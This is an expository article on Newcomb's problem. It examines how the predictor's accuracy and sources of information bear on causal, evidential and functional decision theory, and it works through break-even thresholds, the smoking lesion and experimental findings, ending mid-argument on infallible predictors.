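# The predictor in Newcomb's problem: how its accuracy and its sources of information bear on causal and functional decision theory

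## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is rational to choose, given one's beliefs and aims. An agent may take one or both of two boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice and chosen the contents of one box based on that forecast. Two principles that seem equally safe in everyday life lead to opposite choices here, and philosophers have built rival theories of rational choice around the conflict. How those theories apply depends a good deal on how accurate the predictor is and what information it uses.

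William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

### The boxes and the predictor

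In the now-standard version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. (Both of Nozick's original boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but the agent knows about the $1,000 either way, so the change makes little difference.) The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). If the predictor expected her to one-box, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected her to two-box, it left that box empty. It has already made its prediction and cannot revise it. The agent knows all of this except what the prediction was.

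| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's agent has enormous confidence in the predictor because it has often correctly predicted her choices and those of people like her, and as far as she knows it has never been wrong about hers. To close a loophole, Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that she will decide by tossing a coin.

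He suggested that one might tell a science-fiction story about a being from another planet. The name Omega comes from such a story in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. The essay introduces "a superintelligence from another galaxy, whom we shall call Omega" and gives it a record of 100 correct predictions out of 100. The name was in use by June 2008, when the blog post *Decisions* (2008) quoted the passage. Omega has since become the usual name for the predictor on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, where contributors sometimes treat it as perfect and sometimes as almost perfect.

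### Two arguments

The argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs within each column of the table. If the million is in the box, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Either way, the agent is $1,000 better off with both boxes. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, and by the principle of dominance, a rational agent should take the dominant act.

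The argument for one-boxing needs a figure for the predictor's reliability, and 99 percent is a common choice. An agent who one-boxes then has a 99 percent chance of finding the million, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent who two-boxes has a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 percent chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000. The principle of maximizing expected value favours one-boxing by $979,000. (A far less accurate predictor would leave one-boxing ahead on the same sum.)

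People tend to find one or the other of these arguments obvious. Nozick reported that they split almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". After Martin Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American*, the letters he received favored one-boxing 5 to 2, according to Slate. But in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

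The dispute is partly about when one may reason from dominance. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His argument has the same form as the case for two-boxing, but it is a bad one because studying raises the probability of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states of the world do not depend on the choice.

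The contents of the opaque box correlate almost perfectly with the agent's choice, since agents who leave the $1,000 behind nearly always find the million. But the choice does not affect the contents causally, because nothing the agent does now can put money into the box or take it out. To say whether the contents depend on the choice, one has to decide which sort of dependence counts.

### What each theory holds fixed

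Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished the two in 1978, developing a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is more recent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would be best, given everything that depends on that output. A decision function is the rule that turns an agent's beliefs and goals into an act. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as a mathematical object, like addition. It can run in more than one place, just as many people and machines can carry out the same addition.

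An agent who follows any of these theories imagines each available act in turn, works out how probable the various outcomes are in the imagined scenario, weights their values by those probabilities, and takes the act with the highest total. The theories differ over how she should build the scenario, and so over what she should hold fixed while she varies the act. Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as an equation and invent an agent who obeys it to the letter. Eve follows EDT:

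$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a) \tag{2}$$

*P* is Eve's probability distribution, her degrees of belief about how the world might be, and *x* is whatever she has observed. The script *A* is the set of acts open to her, and *a* is any one of them. OBS and ACT are variables for what she observes and what she does. *V* is the value of the outcome to her, the barred E is the average of *V* weighted by her probabilities, and the vertical bar means "given that". "Argmax" means the *a* that makes the quantity after it largest.

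Eve therefore conditions on the act. She supposes she has just learned that she does *a*, updates all her beliefs as she would on any other news, and works out how well off she then expects to be. Her beliefs about anything that correlates with the act change too. News that she one-boxes would make her 99 percent confident of the million, so she expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000, evidently a slip, since they have it right elsewhere.) Eve cannot update on an act to which she assigns probability zero, so if she were already certain of two-boxing, she could evaluate only two-boxing.

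Carl follows CDT:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x) \tag{3}$$

*G* is a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. The do operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(ACT = *a*), Carl sets the act to *a* by fiat, follows the arrows forward, and recalculates only the variables downstream. In his graph, his predisposition influences both his act and the prediction, but no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. Intervening on the act therefore doesn't change the probability that the opaque box is full.

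Call that probability *p*. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to Carl, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more whatever *p* is, so he two-boxes. A competent predictor can follow the same reasoning, so it leaves the box empty and Carl gets only $1,000. Some defenders of CDT, including James Joyce, reply that the problem is rigged to reward irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that causal decision theorists can concede that a person who knew what was coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while maintaining that one-boxing is still irrational once the boxes are in place.

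Fiona follows FDT:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)) \tag{4}$$

The do operator works as before, but Fiona applies it to a different variable. Besides causes, her graph must include variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever in the world would differ if those outputs differed. The variable with the underlined letters stands for the output of Fiona's own decision function when it runs on her beliefs, her graph and her observations. The underlining means that the actual contents of *P*, *G* and *x* are written into the variable's name. This makes the model refer to itself, but it need not be circular. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves,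 and Fiona can have a variable for her output without yet knowing its value.

Fiona's formula also omits the term OBS = *x*. Her observations are instead inputs to the function, so a different observation gives her a different variable to intervene on. This makes no difference in the ordinary problem, where she sees nothing relevant before choosing. It does matter in a variant where both boxes are transparent. Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million, whereas Eve and Carl take both boxes.

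With the opaque box, Fiona's graph has arrows from the output of her decision function to both her act and the prediction. When she sets the output to one-boxing, the probability of a full box becomes 99 percent; when she sets it to two-boxing, it becomes 1 percent. Her totals are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as Eve's, so she one-boxes too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Carl considers what might happen if he were to choose an act, whereas Fiona considers what would happen if that act were the right one according to FDT.

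### Two calculators

Fiona's second arrow represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. This relation needs a justification because it is neither causation nor mere correlation. They explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an onlooker can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. The calculators may differ in design, and their makers might even have discovered arithmetic independently on different sides of the universe. The displays agree because both calculators compute the same function. They subjunctively depend on that function, meaning that if its output were different, both displays would be different too.

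Suppose that a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. An observer who knew that the colours matched could infer one from the other, just as she could with the sums. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other or on a function that both calculators compute.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what the calculator shows, her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something different if the output had been different. This is why Carl and Fiona agree about most ordinary choices. They disagree when something depends on the decision function but not on the physical act.

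Lewis showed in 1979 that a version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. An agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's act in place of the prediction. The twins run the same decision function, so when Fiona imagines defecting, she imagines her twin defecting as well, and she therefore cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has something like a twin of the agent, in the form of a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If that model is imperfect, the connection between prediction and act weakens but does not vanish, just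 as one calculator is still a useful guide to another's output even if there is a chance of a faulty circuit.

This account is incomplete, as its inventors acknowledge. If a function returns one-boxing on a given input, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returned two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good model for suppositions of this kind. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so one could derive that if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, and equally that it would have held a million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be false, and that people manage to think about how others predict them. This answer is a fair reason to expect that a method for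 handling such suppositions exists, but it does not provide one.

### The smoking lesion

Fiona and Eve make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. Those reasons lead them to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99 percent of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. The agent must decide whether to smoke, but she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

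Eve refrains, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion, and her calculation comes out exactly as it did in Newcomb's problem. Carl smokes, since smoking has no effect on the lesion or the cancer. Fiona also smokes. The output of her decision function affects whether she smokes but not whether she gets cancer, because a lesion does not compute anyone's decision. Most people would agree with CDT and FDT here rather than with EDT.

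It is unclear how much this counts against EDT. Ellery Eells argued that a lesion of this sort would have to work through the agent's desires. An agent who noticed her own craving would already have the bad news, so she would learn nothing more from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If all agents were like Eve, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that frightens her could not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against EDT on other examples.

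The lesion problem is more useful for showing how closely its formal structure matches that of Newcomb's problem. If the predisposition to two-box is relabelled as the lesion, the empty box as death and two-boxing as smoking, Eve can use the same probabilities for both problems and Carl can use the same causal graph. Yet even Carl would treat the two differently if he could act early enough. He would make a binding promise to one-box before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but he would refuse to make a binding promise never to smoke, because it would do nothing for his health. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the problems must differ in some way that matters to the choice. A causal decision theorist can accept that they differ but deny that the difference still matters when the agent reaches the boxes, since the promise works by influencing the prediction,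 which has already been made by then.

Only Fiona has to change her graph between the two problems. It has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction but none to the cancer, and equation 4 doesn't determine when to include one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, and describe working out such dependencies from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They can draw these two graphs by inspection because the predictor models the agent closely and the lesion doesn't model her at all. But a predictor could also be right fairly often using a crude picture of how the agent thinks, a genetic test, or only her nationality. Before Fiona can choose, she has to know whether the prediction depends on her decision function, as the second calculator's answer depends on the function it shares with the first, or is only correlated with her choice, as the lesion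 is.

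## How accurate the predictor has to be

If the correlation between choice and prediction is too weak, EDT and FDT recommend two-boxing, just as CDT does. The usual predictor, which is right 99 times in 100, is far more accurate than it needs to be for the theories to disagree.

### The break-even point

Eve, who follows EDT, needs two probabilities: that the opaque box is full given that she one-boxes, and that it is full given that she two-boxes. Call them *f*₁ and *f*₂. One-boxing is worth *f*₁ × $1,000,000 to her, and two-boxing is worth *f*₂ × $1,000,000 plus the visible $1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

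$$(f_1 - f_2)\times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000$$

The evidential gap, *f*₁ − *f*₂, is how much more probable a full box is given that she one-boxes than given that she two-boxes. For these stakes, the gap has to exceed 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

Most versions of the story give one figure for accuracy, so the reader has to assume that the predictor is equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers. On that assumption, if *p* now stands for the predictor's accuracy instead of Carl's probability that the box is full, then *f*₁ is *p*, *f*₂ is 1 − *p*, and the gap is 2*p* − 1. The gap exceeds 0.001 when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

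| Accuracy *p* | Evidential gap | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 | $99,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | $800,000 | $201,000 | $599,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to one-boxing's lead in expected payoff, because it raises the one-boxer's chance of a million and lowers the two-boxer's by the same amount. A simple example shows why so little accuracy is enough. A predictor that reads the agent correctly with probability 2*p* − 1 and otherwise tosses a fair coin has an overall accuracy of *p*. At the break-even point, it reads her once in a thousand times and tosses the coin the other 999. A one-in-a-thousand chance at a million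 dollars is worth $1,000, which is what she gives up by leaving the visible box.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated the general result. He called extreme reliability inessential, since the two conceptions of rationality still disagree when the agent thinks that the predictive process "will do little better than chance". He measured reliability by averaging the agent's confidence that the process will be right given that she takes the thousand and her confidence that it will be right given that she declines it. The theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is again 0.5005.

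Because Lewis takes an average, his condition also covers predictors that recognize one choice more reliably than the other. Suppose a predictor recognizes only 30 percent of one-boxers but 80 percent of two-boxers. The average is 55 percent and the gap is 0.1. Eve expects $300,000 from one-boxing and $201,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes, even though the predictor is wrong about most one-boxers.

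The two figures are also the agent's own estimates, so the gap between them is zero if she thinks a brilliant predictor is a fraud, and may be large if she trusts a predictor who is a fraud.

The threshold depends on the stakes only through *r*. With the million held constant, it moves like this:

| Visible box | *r* | EDT one-boxes when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
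| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $980,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | never |

So Eve would give up almost $980,000 if the predictor were 99 percent accurate. In the last row, even a perfect predictor only makes her indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. Lewis adds that *r* may be somewhat higher than the dollar amounts suggest, since the first thousand dollars usually matter more to a person than the thousandth thousand. If a million is worth only a hundred times as much to her as a thousand, the threshold rises to 0.505, which is still only slightly better than chance.

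Lewis wanted a low threshold to support his conclusion that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, which he thought "deplorably common in real life", are Newcomb problems. He held that the best way to predict someone is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what it does, and that the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice. A fellow prisoner is probably a poor copy of the agent, unlike the perfect twin of the usual example, but he may still be good enough to meet a low threshold.

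That conclusion needs care, because everyday stakes are rarely a thousand to one. If a person gives up half as much by cooperating as her partner gains, *r* is 0.5, and the two have to be alike enough for each to predict the other correctly 75 percent of the time. Lewis acknowledges in a footnote that if the partners are too different or too random, or *r* is too high, the same choice is rational on every conception of rationality. He doesn't try to settle how many real dilemmas meet the threshold, which is an empirical question.

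A recent computer experiment traced one of these thresholds. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward, for use where it has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. One of their tests was a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability *q* of one-boxing. The predictor, with an accuracy *p* somewhere between 0.5 and 1, read that policy and forecast one-boxing with probability

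$$q(2p-1) + 0.5(2-2p)$$

The first term of this probability covers the cases where the predictor reads the agent, and the second covers those where it tosses a coin. The expected reward is $10 times this probability, plus $1 times the probability 1 − *q* of taking both boxes. The terms containing *q* add up to *q*(20*p* − 11), which is positive when *p* is above 0.55 and negative when it is below. An agent should therefore always one-box above 0.55 and never below it, while at exactly 0.55 every policy has an expected reward of $5.50. The simulated agent did switch at that point in Aryal and colleagues' results, which were averaged over 1,000 episodes.

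They had told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the result mainly confirms that their program does the arithmetic correctly. The result also doesn't count for much against CDT. In the simulation, the environment bases its prediction on the agent's policy, so choosing a policy causally influences the prediction. A causal decision theorist choosing at that stage would also pick one-boxing when the accuracy is above 0.55, for the same reason that Carl would sign a binding promise before the predictor acts.

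### What accuracy changes for Carl and Fiona

When Carl is already standing in front of the boxes, the predictor's accuracy affects how much money he expects but not what he does. Suppose he is sure that he will take both. If the predictor is 80 percent accurate, he gives the opaque box a 20 percent chance of being full, so he values two-boxing at $201,000 and one-boxing at $200,000. If it is 99 percent accurate, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both cases. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, would have taken the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", even with a perfect predictor.

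Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, go further and call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant to the paradox. They use Bayes nets, diagrams of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others, to argue that the cases for one-boxing and two-boxing presuppose different nets connecting choice and prediction. They are right that no improvement in the predictor will turn one argument into the other. But accuracy still determines whether the two arguments reach different conclusions. At *p* = 0.5, Eve and Carl each take both boxes, though for different reasons.

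Fiona's case is closer to Eve's. The model that Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona contains a chance variable that makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99, whatever her decision function returns. This gives her the same totals as Eve, $990,000 and $11,000. If the probability is 0.5005 instead, Fiona's two totals become equal, as Eve's do.

Eve and Fiona have the same break-even point here because, in this model, the prediction is connected to the act only through Fiona's decision function. When only part of the connection runs through that function, only that part, the functional gap, counts for Fiona, so a predictor can be accurate enough for Eve but not for her.

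### A good record without a gap

Accounts of Newcomb's problem usually describe the predictor by its track record. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, say that 99 percent of its similar past predictions were correct. Eve needs to know more than this.

Suppose that a million people have played the game and 990,000 of them took both boxes. A predictor that always predicts two-boxing, without looking at anyone, is right 99 percent of the time. It has also never put money in the opaque box. The probability of a full box is zero for both one-boxers and two-boxers, so the gap is zero, and Eve should take both boxes and collect her $1,000. By Lewis's average, this predictor is only 50 percent accurate, because it is right about all of the two-boxers and none of the one-boxers.

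Two other predictors face the same million people. The first correctly predicts the choices of 80 percent of each group. The second predicts one-boxing for only five people, all of whom do one-box, and two-boxing for everyone else.

| Predictor | Predictions that are right | Full box given one-boxing | Full box given two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
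| Always "two-box" | 99% | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Even-handed | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Timid | 99% | 0.0005 | 0 | $500 | $1,000 |

Eve one-boxes only for the predictor with the worst record.

Everyone the timid predictor expected to one-box did so, and 99 percent of those it expected to two-box did two-box. These figures are probabilities of the choice given the prediction, but Eve needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. The timid predictor correctly identified only five of the 10,000 people who one-boxed. The even-handed predictor correctly identified 8,000 of them, but it also mistook 198,000 of the far more numerous two-boxers for one-boxers, so fewer than 4 percent of its one-box predictions were right. Someone who one-boxes in front of it still has an 80 percent chance of getting a million.

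Converting one kind of probability to the other requires knowing how common one-boxing is, and the story seldom includes that information. Schmidtz and Wright avoid this difficulty by expressing the predictor's accuracy as the probability Eve needs, which is the probability that it predicted one box given that you took one. They take this from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns a probability to each state of the world given each act.

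The original story leaves some room for the difficulty. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) lists the being's past successes and has the reader conclude that its prediction in the present case is "almost certainly" correct. An agent who fully expects to two-box could believe that of a predictor that expects everyone to two-box. Nozick's argument for one-boxing requires her to believe that the prediction is very probably correct given that she one-boxes, and also given that she two-boxes. He clearly meant this, since his argument depends on it, but a string of successes doesn't guarantee it.

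Reporting the results separately for one-boxers and two-boxers avoids this problem. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, does this in its argument for one-boxing, which says that people who take only the opaque box tend to walk away rich and people who take both tend to walk away poor. That difference is an evidential gap, and it makes an overall percentage unnecessary.

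### Why the predictor is nearly infallible anyway

If 50.05 percent accuracy is enough, 99 percent seems far more than necessary. One reason for the higher figure is that it stops the agent from thinking of herself as the exception. In the version that Maitzen and Wilson (2003) quote, the predictor has studied your personality and past behaviour in detail, and you are "practically certain that the Predictor will be right this time". The words "this time" matter because an agent can accept that a predictor is usually right and still suppose that it has misjudged her.

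The predictor's overall accuracy limits how many people it could be guessing about. Suppose it reads some people perfectly and guesses about the rest, with a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right 80 percent of the time overall, it could be guessing about as many as 40 percent of people (60 percent read correctly, plus half of the other 40). Many agents could persuade themselves that they belong to a group that large. At 99 percent accuracy the group shrinks to 2 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is one person in 500.

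Even so, the possibility that the predictor can't read Eve supports two-boxing less than it seems to. If she believes she may be unreadable, her evidential gap equals the probability that she is readable. With the standard stakes, EDT would tell her to take both boxes only if she were more than 99.9 percent sure that the predictor was just guessing about her. A person who says "it's only right 80 percent of the time, so it may well be wrong about me" has therefore given no reason to two-box under EDT. Making the predictor nearly infallible avoids the need to explain this to every reader.

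Higher accuracy also makes the difference in wealth easier to see. Against a 51 percent predictor, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000, and a bystander watching them leave would not notice the difference. At 99 percent, one-boxers are on average 90 times as rich. At the break-even point, an observer would need results from about two million players of each kind before the difference in how often they found the million was two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. With a 99 percent predictor, ten players of each kind would normally leave little doubt. A barely reliable predictor is therefore enough for the argument, but it is hard to see how an agent could learn from its record that she was facing one.

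A less impressive predictor can be useful for testing intuitions. In one variant, the predictor is the agent's great-grandfather, who is long dead and was right about people some 80 percent of the time. He left the two boxes in the attic for her to open when she turned 18. When she goes up to open them, she can see the thousand dollars through the glass. Leaving it there seems absurd in a way that it may not when the predictor is a superintelligence.

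Yet EDT's calculation still favours one-boxing by $599,000. The date of the prediction and the death of the predictor do not affect the calculation, and Lewis thought that the prediction could even come after the choice, provided that the choice had no effect on it. The attic adds a strong sense that the contents of the box are settled. They are just as settled in the usual version, but this is easier to forget when the predictor has godlike powers.

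### What people choose

Experiments with non-philosophers suggest that this kind of forgetting is common. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier results and adds two new studies.

| Participants | Number | Share one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's subjects, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky's subjects, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
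| First new study | 99 | 85% |
| Second new study | 92 | 34% |

The magazine's readers had seen arguments for both sides and chose whether to write in, so their votes are weak evidence about anyone else. The count is closer to 3 to 1 than to Slate's 5 to 2. MacCrimmon and Larson ran a controlled study, but it was tiny, and their subjects may have thought that their choice affected the earlier prediction.

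Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried to rule that out by replacing the mysterious being with a fictitious computer program that worked from an existing database. Twenty-six of their 40 participants still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as though they could influence the outcome without believing that they can.

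The two new studies are more revealing because the predictor had the same record in both. It was a machine on a game show that had made two million predictions without error. The host offered each participant $1,000, to take or refuse, and the machine had already arranged a transfer of $1 million to those it predicted would refuse. In the first study 84 of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing, compared with 31 of 92 in the second.

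The studies differed in three ways. The second study's description added a sentence saying that the machine gathered its information about people before they came on the show. The researchers also recruited participants through a different website, and they changed the questions that checked whether participants understood the payoffs. The first set covered only the cases in which the machine was right, while the second also asked what would happen if it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the new questions account for most of the difference in results, because Shafir and Tversky's description included a similar sentence and most of their participants still one-boxed. To work out what she would get if the machine were wrong, a participant has to picture the money as already there or already absent.

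Because the studies made three changes at once, they cannot show which of them mattered. The researchers also excluded about 70 percent of each study's original participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks or not following the instructions, so the results describe an unusually careful minority. But choices swung by 51 percentage points while the predictor's record stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose by estimating the evidential gap and comparing it with the stakes.

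The researchers propose that people treat any extremely strong correlation as if it were causal, without quite believing that it is. If so, the near-infallible predictor has a drawback for comparing theories, because it encourages people to one-box for a reason that the story explicitly rules out. A predictor that is right 80 percent of the time might prompt this reaction less often, though neither new study included one.

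Participants were also asked to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had done, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Even a convinced two-boxer who trusts the machine should hope to learn that she refused the thousand, since that would mean she was almost certainly a millionaire. In the second study, 56 of the 61 who took the thousand said they would rather learn that they had taken it. Perhaps they wanted to be consistent, or perhaps they did not think that two million correct predictions about other people were evidence of how much money they themselves had.

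## A perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one

Some people who would take both boxes if the predictor were right 99% of the time become less sure if it is never wrong. In the usual expected-value calculation, the last percentage point of accuracy matters no more than any other. But a perfect predictor also rules out two of the four outcomes in the payoff table, the ones in which the prediction is wrong.

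| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | never happens |
| Agent two-boxes | never happens | $1,000 |

A 99 percent accurate predictor occasionally puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for someone who takes both boxes, and occasionally leaves it empty for someone who takes only that box. A perfect predictor never makes either mistake. The dominance argument compares the one-boxer's $1,000,000 with a two-boxer's $1,001,000, and the two-boxer's $1,000 with a one-boxer's $0, but with a perfect predictor nobody ever gets $1,001,000 or $0. The only remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and the agent seems to be choosing between them.

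Boris Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Nozick and Isaac Levi both noticed the temptation to one-box in this version of the problem and two-box in others. He also refers readers to Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988).

Some of the temptation may come from doubts about the story. A flawless record could make an agent suspect that her choice affects the prediction, or that she has no real choice. Some people refuse to answer because they think nobody could be certain that a predictor is infallible. (Whether computational limits rule out perfect prediction is a separate question.) Giving the predictor a small error rate avoids these doubts, but it doesn't settle whether perfection would matter if the agent accepted the story.

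### What "infallible" means

Causal decision theorists can accept that two of the outcomes never happen and still recommend two-boxing. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Under their rule, she multiplies the value of each outcome by her probability that the act would lead to it. As in Carl's calculation, the opaque box has the same contents whichever act she imagines.

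Suppose an agent facing a perfect predictor takes one box and finds the million. On the causal view, if she had taken the other box as well, the million would still have been there, she would have left with $1,001,000, and the predictor would have been wrong. This is consistent with its perfect record because she did not take the other box. Before choosing, she can be certain that if she takes both boxes, the predictor will turn out to have expected it. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to take both, the predictor *would have* expected it, and causal decision theorists regard this second claim as false when she is actually about to take one box.

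If the predictor were infallible in a stronger sense, it would have been right whatever she had done. Gibbard and Harper's rule would then favour one-boxing, since she would get a million if she took one box and only a thousand if she took both. But yesterday's prediction would also depend on today's choice, which the story appears to rule out. A perfect record, however long, doesn't show that a predictor is infallible in this sense.

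Sobel also treats certainty and near-certainty together. According to *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, a review of one of his later books, he considers agents who are "sure, or nearly sure" that someone has correctly predicted whatever they are going to do, and asks whether any choice would survive reflection once they had made it. In what he calls the Samarra problem, none would. The name comes from the tale of a man who flees to Samarra to escape Death and finds Death waiting there. Wherever the man decides to go, his decision gives him a reason to wish he had gone somewhere else. Sobel argues that Newcomb's problem, by contrast, has a rational solution. For a causal decision theorist, two-boxing survives reflection however accurate the predictor is, because an agent who has decided to take both boxes, and infers that the opaque one is empty, still prefers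 a thousand dollars to nothing.

### Whether the last step should matter

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Arif Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a nearly infallible one, and that people who do so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. He uses "infallible" in the weaker sense, to mean that the predictor is "certainly actually correct".

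The illusion is probably the certainty effect, since *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites the 1953 paper in which Maurice Allais described it. In a common version of Allais's example, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. But when they then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the second. In both pairs, the riskier option replaces an 11 percent chance of $1 million with a 10 percent chance of $5 million and changes nothing else, so anyone who maximizes expected utility should take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. People seem to give the 1 percent chance of nothing more weight when the alternative is certain.

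There is a simple way to see why wavering at the last step is hard to defend. Imagine an agent who would one-box against a perfect predictor because she thinks it makes her $999,000 better off. She then learns that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor has broken down and tossed a coin. If it has, two-boxing makes her $1,000 better off. Averaging her own two verdicts gives

$$0.999 \times 999{,}000 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 998{,}000$$

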